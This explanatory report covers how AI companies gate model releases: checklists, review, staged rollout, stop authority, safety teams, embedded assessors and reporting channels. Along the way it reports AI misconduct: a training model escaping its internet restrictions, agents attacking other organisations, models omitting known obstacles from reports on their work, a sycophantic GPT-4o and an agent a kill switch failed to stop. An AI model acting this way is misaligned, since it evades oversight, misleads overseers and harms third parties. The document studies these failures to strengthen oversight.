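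It is harder to tell whether a rule made the difference. The published statements don't give the score the model needed or the rank of the researchers who objected. OpenAI had also just paused training after another model got onto the internet and was under unusual scrutiny, so executives might have made the same decision without any gate. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but argued that such choices shouldn't depend solely on a company's voluntary process.

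OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, acknowledged that the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That sounds close to one of the faults that led OpenAI to scrap GPT-6.1. The new model may still be much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect, but without a published limit, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI held both to the same standard.

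Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed doesn't necessarily fix the underlying problem. After a failure, a gate should therefore require some new tests as well as a rerun of the old ones.

### What checklists achieved in surgery

A checklist is a simple way to make a team confirm each condition before going further. The best-known evidence concerns the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist. Surgical teams go through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room.

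In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested a surgical checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with serious complications fell from 11% to 7%.

Five years later, *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) found no clear benefit. It compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist. Deaths within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be chance. The margin of error runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so the checklists may have helped a little but didn't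 halve deaths.

Several things could explain the gap between the studies:

- Ontario's hospitals had fewer deaths to prevent. In the 2009 study, deaths fell most clearly at the four hospitals in poorer countries, from 2.1% to 1.0%. At the four in richer countries they fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be chance.
- The hospitals in the 2009 study had volunteered. Local leaders introduced the checklist and trained the staff, and researchers collected data throughout. In Ontario, the government required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one.
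- Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in almost every operation, but they may have counted operations where someone ticked the boxes without a discussion.
- The 2009 study had no comparison group, so other improvements at those hospitals could account for part of the fall.

A later trial suggests that a checklist can help in a rich country if staff use it properly. Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the WHO checklist at two Norwegian hospitals, one surgical speciality at a time, in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, but the fall in deaths was not statistically significant. The veterans' hospitals that reduced surgical deaths combined checklists with team training and a year of coaching.

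The danger with an AI release checklist is that a tired engineer will complete it alone at midnight and tick items without checking them. Better wording can make this harder. She can tick "monitoring checked" without looking at anything, but to fill in "runs recorded: ___ out of ___" she has to look up the numbers. Reading the answers aloud with the approver would take perhaps ten minutes, and the approver could ask why any runs are missing.

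### A second person's approval

Under *two-person review*, a change takes effect only after a second qualified person has approved it. Software companies commonly use it for code. If a careful reviewer catches 80% of the faults that the author missed, the same reviewer would catch only 40% after approving half of all changes without reading them. Two junior engineers reviewing each other's work may do worse still, because they are likely to miss the same things.

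In 2025 the AI company xAI had repeated problems with changes to its chatbot, Grok. Grok's *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that affects all its answers. In February, an employee added an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk, xAI's founder, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), the employee thought the change would help and didn't ask anyone. Users spotted the instruction and xAI removed it.

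Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He added, in a post quoted in VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*, that he wished the person had asked for confirmation first. But a newcomer can't be expected to know unwritten rules. If the software had blocked any change without a second approval, the employee would have needed confirmation whether or not they knew the culture.

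At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, someone changed the prompt again, and Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said in a statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, that the person had bypassed an existing review process. The company promised checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers day and night.

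Less than two months later, at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated a different piece of code, which fed old instructions back into Grok. The chatbot posted antisemitic messages, and the update stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from Senator Hickenlooper's office, asked which of the promised checks xAI had put in place. xAI's account of the July failure doesn't mention whether anyone had reviewed the update. A review rule that covered only the prompt would have missed this update, so review has to cover everything that can alter a model's instructions.

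Both of the later changes happened late at night, when a good reviewer is hard to find. A company could ban non-urgent changes at those hours. It should still let one person undo a change without a second approval, since waiting for one would prolong the harm.

### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a company gives a model to a small group first and widens access if nothing goes wrong. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, starting with a limited set of organisations. *Rollback* means returning everyone to the previous version.

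If a fault harms one user in 10,000 each day, and the company takes four days to notice it and roll back, a release to 100 million people would harm 40,000 of them, while a release to 1% of them would harm 400. A smaller group produces fewer reports, so the company might take longer to notice, but even after ten days the total would be only 1,000.

Rare faults can still go unnoticed in a small first stage. A fault that harms one in ten million users each day would appear about once every ten days among a million users, and the company might well have widened access by then. Testers can also measure the wrong thing. GPT-4o passed its A/B test, which was a small first stage, because OpenAI was mainly measuring whether people liked the answers.

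Each stage of a release needs its own gate, with the results that would trigger a rollback written down beforehand and someone on duty to act on those results. OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on a Thursday, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI adjusted the system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

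A company can't roll back an *open-weight* model after release, because people can keep the copies they download. OpenAI postponed one in July 2025 to do more safety tests, and a research leader explained, "This one can't be deprecated" (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). The launch gate for such a model therefore needs to be stricter.

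### Letting anyone stop the work

*Stop authority* is a rule that lets any worker halt work over a safety concern without prior approval. The classic example is the cord above Toyota's assembly lines. A worker who sees a problem pulls the cord, which lights a signal and brings a team leader. The line stops only if they haven't fixed the problem by the time the car reaches the end of that workstation. Most pulls therefore disrupt production very little, and the worker gets help within moments.

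People who have a cord to pull don't always use it. BBC News reported in 2007 that workers pulled the cord 2,000 times a week at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, and twice a week at a new Ford plant in Michigan. It attributed the difference to a long history of mistrust between Ford's workers and managers. The two plants may also have counted pulls differently or had different numbers of faults, but these differences would have to be very large to explain a thousandfold gap.

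Oil and gas companies commonly have *stop-work* rules, which give everyone on site the right to stop work. Ragain and colleagues (2011) surveyed more than 2,600 workers in the industry, who reported stepping in on only about two in five of the unsafe acts they saw. The survey came from a firm that sells safety training, and it relied on workers' memories, so it probably overstates how often they stepped in. It also counted any attempt to intervene, so formal stops are presumably rarer.

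AI companies could let junior engineers stop test and training runs more easily than they could let them stop releases. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The published account doesn't explain the delay, but staff may have needed time to understand the alert or to find someone with permission to stop the run.

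If the engineer on duty could stop the run first and investigate afterwards, the delay might shrink to minutes. Engineers can usually restart training from a saved copy. If each stop loses an hour of computing and nine alerts in ten are false, the company loses ten hours for every real problem it stops, which is worthwhile if the problem is a model attacking other people's computers.

A junior engineer could be allowed to freeze a staged rollout at its current size until the approver has reviewed her concern. The approver would still decide whether to cancel the rollout. Managers should also count how often people use such powers. If nobody has stopped anything in a year of rapid launches, the most likely explanation is that people are afraid to.

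### The case for releasing early

Some people in the industry think that strict gates can make AI less safe by delaying what companies learn from real use. OpenAI has long defended *iterative deployment*, which means releasing models early and often, watching what happens and correcting the faults. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it argued that a gradual series of releases also gives the public and governments time to understand the technology and adapt.

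Testing before launch can miss rare failures. Suppose a model behaves badly in one conversation out of 100,000. Testers who run 10,000 conversations have only about a 10% chance of seeing the problem, but a million real conversations would almost certainly include several cases. Users also do things that testers don't expect. After the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI wrote that it hadn't fully recognised how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

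The same failure shows the main weakness of the argument, because feedback from real use misled OpenAI twice. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which it believes probably made the flattery worse. Early users' approval then helped persuade it to launch.

Critics also object that the public bears the risk without agreeing to it. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, told the Science Media Centre that nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison is fair for GPT-6.1 Astra, whose faults OpenAI already knew about, but less so for faults that only wide use can reveal, since carmakers also discover some faults after sale and recall the cars.

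Iterative deployment is easiest to defend when a fault does limited harm, shows up quickly and can be reversed. An irritating tone meets all three conditions, but help with a cyberattack doesn't reliably meet any of them, because the damage may be done before anyone looks at the records. Harm can also occur before release. Mint notes that many of the known incidents at OpenAI involved internal models that the company never planned to release, so a launch gate would not have prevented them. Those models needed a gate before testing that required, for example, confirmation that their internet access was blocked.

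If the monitoring software fails on long runs, it will probably fail on users' long tasks too. The lead in the invented example might tell his engineer to release the model and learn from its users, but the company would then have no records of those tasks to learn from.

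## Safety teams inside AI companies

At the larger AI companies, a safety team does much of the work of running the tests for a launch gate and judging the results. Junior engineers on other teams can also consult its members, who are experienced and usually aren't responsible for the launch date. How much they can help an engineer depends on how well they know her work and whether anyone has to act on their advice.

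### What a safety team does during a release

Safety teams decide which dangers to test for, then run the tests and interpret the results. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* describes Anthropic's Frontier Red Team in late 2024. Newton Cheng, who ran its cybersecurity testing, launched a thousand copies of a model instructed to hack simulated targets, and watched one search for a weakness. The team ran thousands of tests on Anthropic's latest model that October. Logan Graham, who led the team, had to decide when a model was too dangerous to release. A safety team may also recommend safeguards, check that they work and write the safety report the company publishes with the model.

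Google DeepMind has kept some tests hidden from the engineers who build the model. According to its technical report on Gemini 1.5 (2024), a group outside the development team ran these tests at major milestones and gave the engineers only general findings. Engineers who knew the exact questions could train the model to answer them, even by accident, and a good score would mean little. So a junior engineer might learn that her model gives dangerous advice about chemistry, but not which question revealed it.

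Most other help has no such limit. In the invented example of the missing monitoring records, the engineer could take the problem to someone on the safety team who has worked on ten launches. He may have seen the same software fail before. He could lend her a script for comparing the lengths of the runs, or read some of the records himself and tell her whether he would trust the result. He may also know the person who approves the release, and could raise the gap with them under his own name. Asking him should risk her reputation less than asking her lead, because he doesn't write her performance review.

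However, he may know little about her particular test, and ten other teams may want his time in the same week.

### Four ways to organise the work

Companies organise safety work in four main ways, and often combine them. The table describes the usual form of each.

| Arrangement | Who sets its budget | Whom it reports to | Can it block a release? | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central team that approves | Top executives | The chief executive or the board | Yes, unless someone at the top overrules it | Work queues up, and hurried teams find a way round it |
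| Central team that advises | Top executives or the head of research | The head of research or safety | No | Product managers listen politely and launch anyway |
| Safety staff embedded in engineering teams | The product team's manager | The same manager, sometimes with a second line to a central team | Only by persuading the manager | They come to share the team's deadline and assumptions |
| Volunteer network of trained engineers | Nobody; members' managers spare their time | Their ordinary managers | No | Volunteers have least time just before a launch |

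#### Teams that approve

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), once a model reaches a specified level of dangerous ability, the company can make it generally available only after a governance body accepts the written case for its safety. Anthropic's 2025 policy had two people, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether safeguards were adequate. The version in force since July 2026, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), also covers written risk reports and how outsiders review them.

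A safety board's power to approve releases helps only if teams submit their work to it. OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint safety board that was supposed to review major releases. In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without the board's approval, as Microsoft confirmed to the New York Times in 2024. A junior engineer on that project might reasonably have assumed that the board had approved the test.

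Approval can also be slow. In 2025, NPR reported that Meta planned to speed it up by having software handle up to 90% of its product risk reviews. Previously, a team had to satisfy human reviewers before it could launch an update. Under the plan, it would usually fill in a questionnaire and get an instant decision. Meta said that people would still review new and complex issues. But whoever fills in the form now has much more influence over the result. If a junior engineer doesn't recognise a risk, she will probably answer the question about it wrongly, and no reviewer will be there to notice. Meta has a separate, stricter rule for its most capable models. Under its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), it doesn't release a model that it rates as high-risk until it has reduced the risk.

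#### Teams that advise

OpenAI's arrangement is mainly advisory. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff examines the evidence about a model's dangerous abilities and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leaders then decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee could delay a launch over safety concerns. Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), staff likewise send an assessment and a recommendation to executives, who decide.

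An advisory team can be powerful if executives nearly always follow its advice, but outsiders can't tell whether they do because companies rarely publish how often they reject a recommendation. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* cites a survey of people who audit algorithms, in which 80% had made recommendations that their clients or employers didn't carry out. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Mint that without hard constraints a company can easily talk itself into cutting tests short to keep up with its rivals.

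#### Embedded staff and volunteers

In 2023, Meta broke up its central Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to the group building generative AI products. Safety staff embedded in a product team can influence a design while it is still easy to change, and junior engineers sitting nearby can ask them questions. But they often work for the manager who has to meet the launch date. If a safety engineer delays three launches in a row, the manager may prefer to spend that salary on another programmer. The company can reduce this pressure by having a central team pay embedded staff and write their performance reviews.

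Microsoft has a central Office of Responsible AI and a network of "champions", employees in other teams who help colleagues recognise problems and know whom to call about them. Managers can nominate champions, so not all of them are volunteers. In its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), Microsoft counted more than 400 people working on responsible AI, over half of them full-time and the rest alongside another job. A champion is probably the easiest person for a junior colleague to approach, but champions have the least time to help when she most needs it, because everyone on the team is busy with the same launch.

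A good combination for a junior engineer would be a champion in her own team to consult first and a central team with the power to stop the release. She could get quick answers to small questions and would know where to take large ones.

### Who takes the blame for a delay

The safety team can protect a junior engineer by taking over her concern, but then someone on the team has to deliver the bad news, which researchers found in 2022 and 2023 could be risky. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* draws on 25 interviews, mostly with people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies. Colleagues usually welcomed these ethics workers in principle, but product managers controlled the time and money and resisted recommendations that threatened the launch date.

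The ethics staff often had no formal power to demand changes, so they relied on tact and personal contacts. One interviewee, Dave (all names are pseudonyms), would find out who had the most influence on a team and make sure that person attended when he presented his results. Another, Kate, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help make a better product.

Managers also wanted numbers. James, an intern at a large platform company, had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restraining it. He never saw anyone produce evidence that strong. He also had three bosses in three months, because the company kept reorganising its teams. Ethics staff could lose the contacts they relied on with each reorganisation. A junior engineer would have the same difficulty if the safety colleague who helped with her last launch had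 moved to another team.

Companies judged employees on launches and business targets, so slowing a launch could damage a career. Dave left one company because he feared he would discover a serious problem near a launch and have to become a whistleblower without protection. He said that the people under this pressure were often "not senior enough to be making those decisions". So a safety team can also have junior engineers who lack authority, and passing a concern to one of them may not get it resolved.

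The interviews mainly reflect the ethics workers' side. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who agreed may have had more to complain about, or those with the worst stories may have been too afraid to talk. One director outside ethics worked in a part of his company that academics had repeatedly criticised for racial bias in its algorithms. He said he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team, and that ethical problems rarely surfaced near a launch because the company was well managed.

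For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people in the United States who had worked on AI ethics in industry within the previous three years. AI ethics teams had added steps to the normal release process, standardised documentation and built tools that other engineers could reuse, but they were much less successful at changing the products themselves.

Their best arguments were that a change would help the company comply with regulation or would improve the product's quality. Problems that fit neither argument tended to get little attention, a result Ahlawat and colleagues call "minimum viable ethics". The missing monitoring records fit the quality argument well, since an engineer can say the company doesn't know whether its test result is right. A worry that lonely users will become too attached to a chatbot is harder to present as a quality problem,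 especially if those users like the product.

Both interview studies cover ethics staff in the years before AI agents began breaking into other companies' systems, and safety teams at the leading laboratories may now have more influence. Deng and colleagues' 2026 review found that more companies had established test procedures, but that responsible AI was still a low priority. None of the three papers can show how often a safety team now changes a release at OpenAI or Anthropic.

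### Whether engineers leave safety to the specialists

When a company hires specialists, its other employees may also take less responsibility for safety. Some ethics workers in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* described product teams that treated ethics as "somebody else's problem" and tried to hand over all of the work. This was also impractical, because the product teams understood the models better. Daniels and colleagues found that offshore engineers in safety-minded teams took more shortcuts under deadlines, possibly for a similar reason.

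A safety team that checks every launch can leave a company better off even if engineers rely on it and become less careful. As a rough illustration, suppose that engineers find half of the serious faults in their own work, and that a new safety team finds 60% of those they miss. Together they find 80% of the faults. If the engineers then become less careful and find only 30%, the company still finds 72% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6), compared with 50% before it had the team.

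But a small team can't check every launch. If it has time for only one in four, and the engineers are less careful on all of them, the company finds about 41% of the faults (0.25 × 72% + 0.75 × 30%). That is fewer than the 50% it found before it had a safety team.

No study in this literature has measured how much less careful engineers become when their company has a safety team, so the effect could be small. A safety team can also make engineers more careful, because a good specialist teaches colleagues what to look for. Before companies had specialists, fairness testing often depended on whether an engineer happened to care about it. That is a poor alternative to a safety team, and removing the team wouldn't necessarily make engineers more careful.

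The company can limit the problem by telling each team which checks the specialists will do and which they won't. The safety team could also choose some launches at random for a full check, so that no team can count on being checked or on being skipped. The most useful habit for a junior engineer is to ask what the safety team looked at, because "Safety has signed off" might mean that someone examined her test records or only read her summary.

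### NASA's technical authority

NASA tried to give its specialists more independence after losing the shuttle *Columbia*. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in 2003 that the shuttle programme paid for much of its own safety oversight. Safety staff could either approve the programme's analysis or argue against people who had more information and more engineers. The Board wanted someone outside the programme to have the power to demand proof that the shuttle was safe.

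It recommended an independent technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for schedules or costs. Only this authority could grant exceptions to technical requirements. It would also decide what counted as an abnormal event, which mattered because, over many flights, managers had come to treat falling foam as a routine maintenance problem.

In 2005, NASA gave named engineers authority over particular technical subjects. A year later, it moved much of this authority to the engineering departments of its regional centres, closer to the work. It now has separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and health. If one disagrees with a programme manager, the dispute goes up both chains of command, to the head of NASA if necessary.

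An early test came in June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after the accident. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety advised against launching *Discovery*, because foam might still come off parts of the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, overruled them. He argued that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged, and that a long delay would put later flights under more pressure. The two officials recorded their objections but didn't appeal, because they accepted that the crew could wait safely on the station. *Discovery* launched on 4 July and returned safely.

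Griffin knew who disagreed with him and why, whereas the people who made the final decision to launch *Challenger* didn't know that the engineers still objected. One safe flight doesn't show that he was right, though. The episode shows that the technical authority couldn't stop the head of the agency from launching.

An AI company could copy the arrangement by having its board set the safety team's budget and letting only that team grant exceptions to launch conditions. The chief executive could overrule the team, but only in writing and with the board's knowledge. A junior engineer who was missing records would then request an exception from someone who had nothing to gain from meeting the launch date.

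Independence also has drawbacks. Specialists outside a project hear about its problems later and understand them less well, which is probably one reason NASA moved its authority closer to the engineers. Outside specialists would find it harder to keep up at an AI company than at NASA, because the shuttle's design changed slowly, while an evaluation team may replace most of its tests within a year.

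### How OpenAI's safety teams have changed

A safety team also needs to last long enough for people to know whom to ask. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported Leike's complaint that safety had come second to products. Leike also said the team had been "struggling for compute", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. OpenAI closed the team the same week they left and moved its work into other research groups.

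Leike's complaint shows why it matters who controls a team's computing budget. The company had publicly promised his team computing power, but other people decided each week whose jobs ran on the chips.

Gizmodo reports that in February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which seems to have been Superalignment's successor. Johannes Heidecke, who led Safety Systems, announced his departure in July. OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left within a year of joining. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* describes her as reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist.

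In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also split up its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI denied disbanding it. A spokesperson quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) said that the leaders of research on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Both accounts may describe the same arrangement, with specialists spread across several teams but under one senior person.

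Spreading specialists out could help a junior engineer if one of them now works near her. But frequent changes make it harder for her to know who can help, and experienced people who leave take their knowledge of past tests with them. Some departures are normal at a company growing so quickly. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra weeks after the reported split, so the changes hadn't removed the company's ability to stop a release.

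#### David Robinson's resignation

Robinson, who resigned in October 2026, had done this work for three and a half years. He helped draft OpenAI's preparedness framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models, according to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*. That averages one launch every three and a half months.

Robinson argues in his Atlantic essay, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, that OpenAI relies too much on iterative deployment. He cites the attack on Hugging Face and a later case in which an emergency "kill switch" failed to stop an AI agent. He thinks AI companies should work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He also wants them to learn from safety experts in those industries.

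People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* quotes Robinson as writing that people should look beyond "specific rules or new laws" to culture. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he considered staying to push for change, but thought it nearly impossible at the speed the company was moving. If someone with his experience felt unable to slow the company down, a second-year engineer has little chance of doing so alone.

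OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It had done both in the previous few weeks, but only after its models had attacked other organisations, and Robinson objects to that order of events.

His comparison with nuclear power is most useful when applied to layers of checks. If three independent checks each miss 20% of faults, together they miss only 0.8% (0.2³). But checks by three people are hardly independent if all three have to finish by the same evening and rely on the same summary. To benefit from layers, an AI company would need to add reviewers and also give each one separate time and separate access to the evidence.

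### Outside assessors with desks inside

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began bringing in outside safety researchers to work inside the companies. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has had outsiders run independent tests, review its methods and try its models on real expert tasks. But short visits limit what outsiders can do. Three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a person's.

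#### Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six people from METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models, had received desks, company laptops and access to internal tools. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how the models work. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the removed content.

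Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the six METR evaluators inside Anthropic can't share their work there even with METR colleagues who work on other Anthropic projects. Anthropic compares them to the inspectors whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is generous, because Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement, while a bank can't send its inspectors away.

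Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Nothing in the published terms limits this to senior people, so junior staff can speak to the team too. Other assessors have fewer rights. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio, for instance, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

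#### OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" for outside assessors in September. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, whose terms are narrower:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. It will assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.
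- Transluce has about six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, with a longer study planned for early 2027.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers to monitor and correct training.

The assessors can use some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring records, but none has access to Slack, the messaging system where staff hold much of their daily discussion. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

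It is much harder for a junior engineer at OpenAI to speak to assessors such as Apollo. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can interview. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer therefore couldn't rely on this route to mention a problem without her managers finding out. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She thinks these conversations matter because employees can tell assessors what they have missed.

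Apollo also can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, and a junior engineer's account of one odd test may well be wrong. But if the only evidence is what she saw, OpenAI can keep the substance out of the report by refusing to confirm it, though Apollo can report the refusal.

OpenAI responded that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. These agreements are the company's first of their kind, and no law required them.

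OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers at the start of October may discourage staff further. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak wrote that the company had blamed the way he communicated with METR but given him no details, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI said in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that all three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Either way, a junior engineer who doesn't know exactly what the rules allow will probably avoid talking to an assessor.

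She could reduce the danger by asking for written rules on what employees can discuss with assessors. The company could also publish these rules to all staff so that no one has to ask for them.

Even the METR team at Anthropic has only six people, and its main power is to publish reports, which may take months. An engineer who finds a gap in her test records two evenings before a release should therefore go first to the company's own safety team, which may be able to get the release delayed that night.

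## Reporting channels, legal protection and learning from near misses

If a junior engineer raises a concern with her lead and the safety team and gets no useful answer, she can try an *internal reporting channel*, which bypasses her managers. This may be a compliance officer, a hotline or a board committee. If that also fails, the law may protect her when she goes to a regulator, but how much depends on where she works and what her job is.

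### How a channel handles a concern

Suppose the company in the invented example released its model without anyone looking into the 400 missing records. The engineer reports this to the channel, which should deal with it in four steps:

- *Receipt*: someone confirms in writing that the report has arrived and names the person handling it.
- *Independent assessment*: a person who took no part in the release, and doesn't work for anyone who did, compares the lengths of the runs and judges whether the gap matters.
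- *Reply*: the engineer learns what the assessor found and why.
- *Appeal*: if she thinks the assessor misunderstood the problem, someone more senior looks at it again.

Unless a junior engineer gets an acknowledgment and a reply when she reports a concern, she can't tell whether the investigation is slow or the company is only pretending to listen. Independent review is the hardest part of a reporting channel to arrange, because the people who understand a test best are usually the ones who ran it.

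An ordinary reporting channel is too slow for the last days before a release. If it takes a week to confirm that a report was received, the public will already be using the model. So a company also needs a way for engineers to reach someone that same evening who can delay the release.

### A nuclear regulator's programme

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, has published a lot about its own channel for raising disagreements. Its *differing professional opinions* programme lets an employee or contractor formally dispute a position the agency has already adopted. A separate *non-concurrence* process covers documents still in draft, so it is the closer match for an AI release that nobody has approved yet.

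Under the NRC directive (2023), employees should first try an informal discussion. If that fails, the employee submits a form describing the agency's position, her own view, the likely consequences of ignoring it and the alternatives she proposes. A programme manager checks that the case qualifies and may try to settle it quickly.

Otherwise, a panel reviews it, normally with three members. The employee can suggest members, and one should come from her list. The chair is a senior official, usually from another office, and can never be her supervisor or her supervisor's boss. The panel first agrees a written summary of the dispute with her, to avoid spending months on the wrong question. It should ignore her qualifications and possible motives, which would help a second-year engineer.

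The panel's report doesn't bind the senior manager who makes the decision, but that manager must give the employee reasons. Employees, but not contractors, can then appeal to the agency's top executive or, in some cases, to the commissioners.

Someone who wants to keep their name confidential can file through a manager who acts as a go-between. The NRC doesn't promise that this will always keep the name confidential, and it sends fully anonymous reports elsewhere.

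#### Speed

The programme has often been slow. In 2000, the inspector general's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* found that some cases had lasted years. A review panel recommended a maximum of 120 days and a right of appeal (NRC, 2002). By 2023 the goal was 135 business days for a decision and another 77 for an appeal, so a case that met both targets could still take about ten months.

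In March 2026 the agency cut its target time for a decision to between 11 and 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Staff now rank each case by its importance to safety, and reviewers put their other work aside until they finish. Two trial runs took an average of 7.5 business days, but both were non-concurrence cases, which the agency had always handled faster. The change was part of a political push to speed up licensing. Two trials are too few to confirm what the agency's top executive told Nuclear News, that reviews would be just as thorough.

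The reviewers' protected time is the feature an AI company could copy most easily. Even 11 business days would be too long for the engineer with two evenings left, but short enough to fix a monitoring fault before the next release.

#### Use and outcomes

Few people use the programme. Employees filed 28 opinions between 2004 and 2014, according to the NRC (2014), and the agency issued 24 decisions. The agency makes hundreds or thousands of decisions a year overall, but its two formal processes now receive about ten cases a year or fewer combined.

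Few filings could mean that staff settle most disputes informally or that they are afraid to file. Harrison (2018) therefore concluded in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* that a rise or fall in filings doesn't measure how well the programme works. Similarly, an AI company whose hotline received no calls last year can't tell from that alone whether the hotline works.

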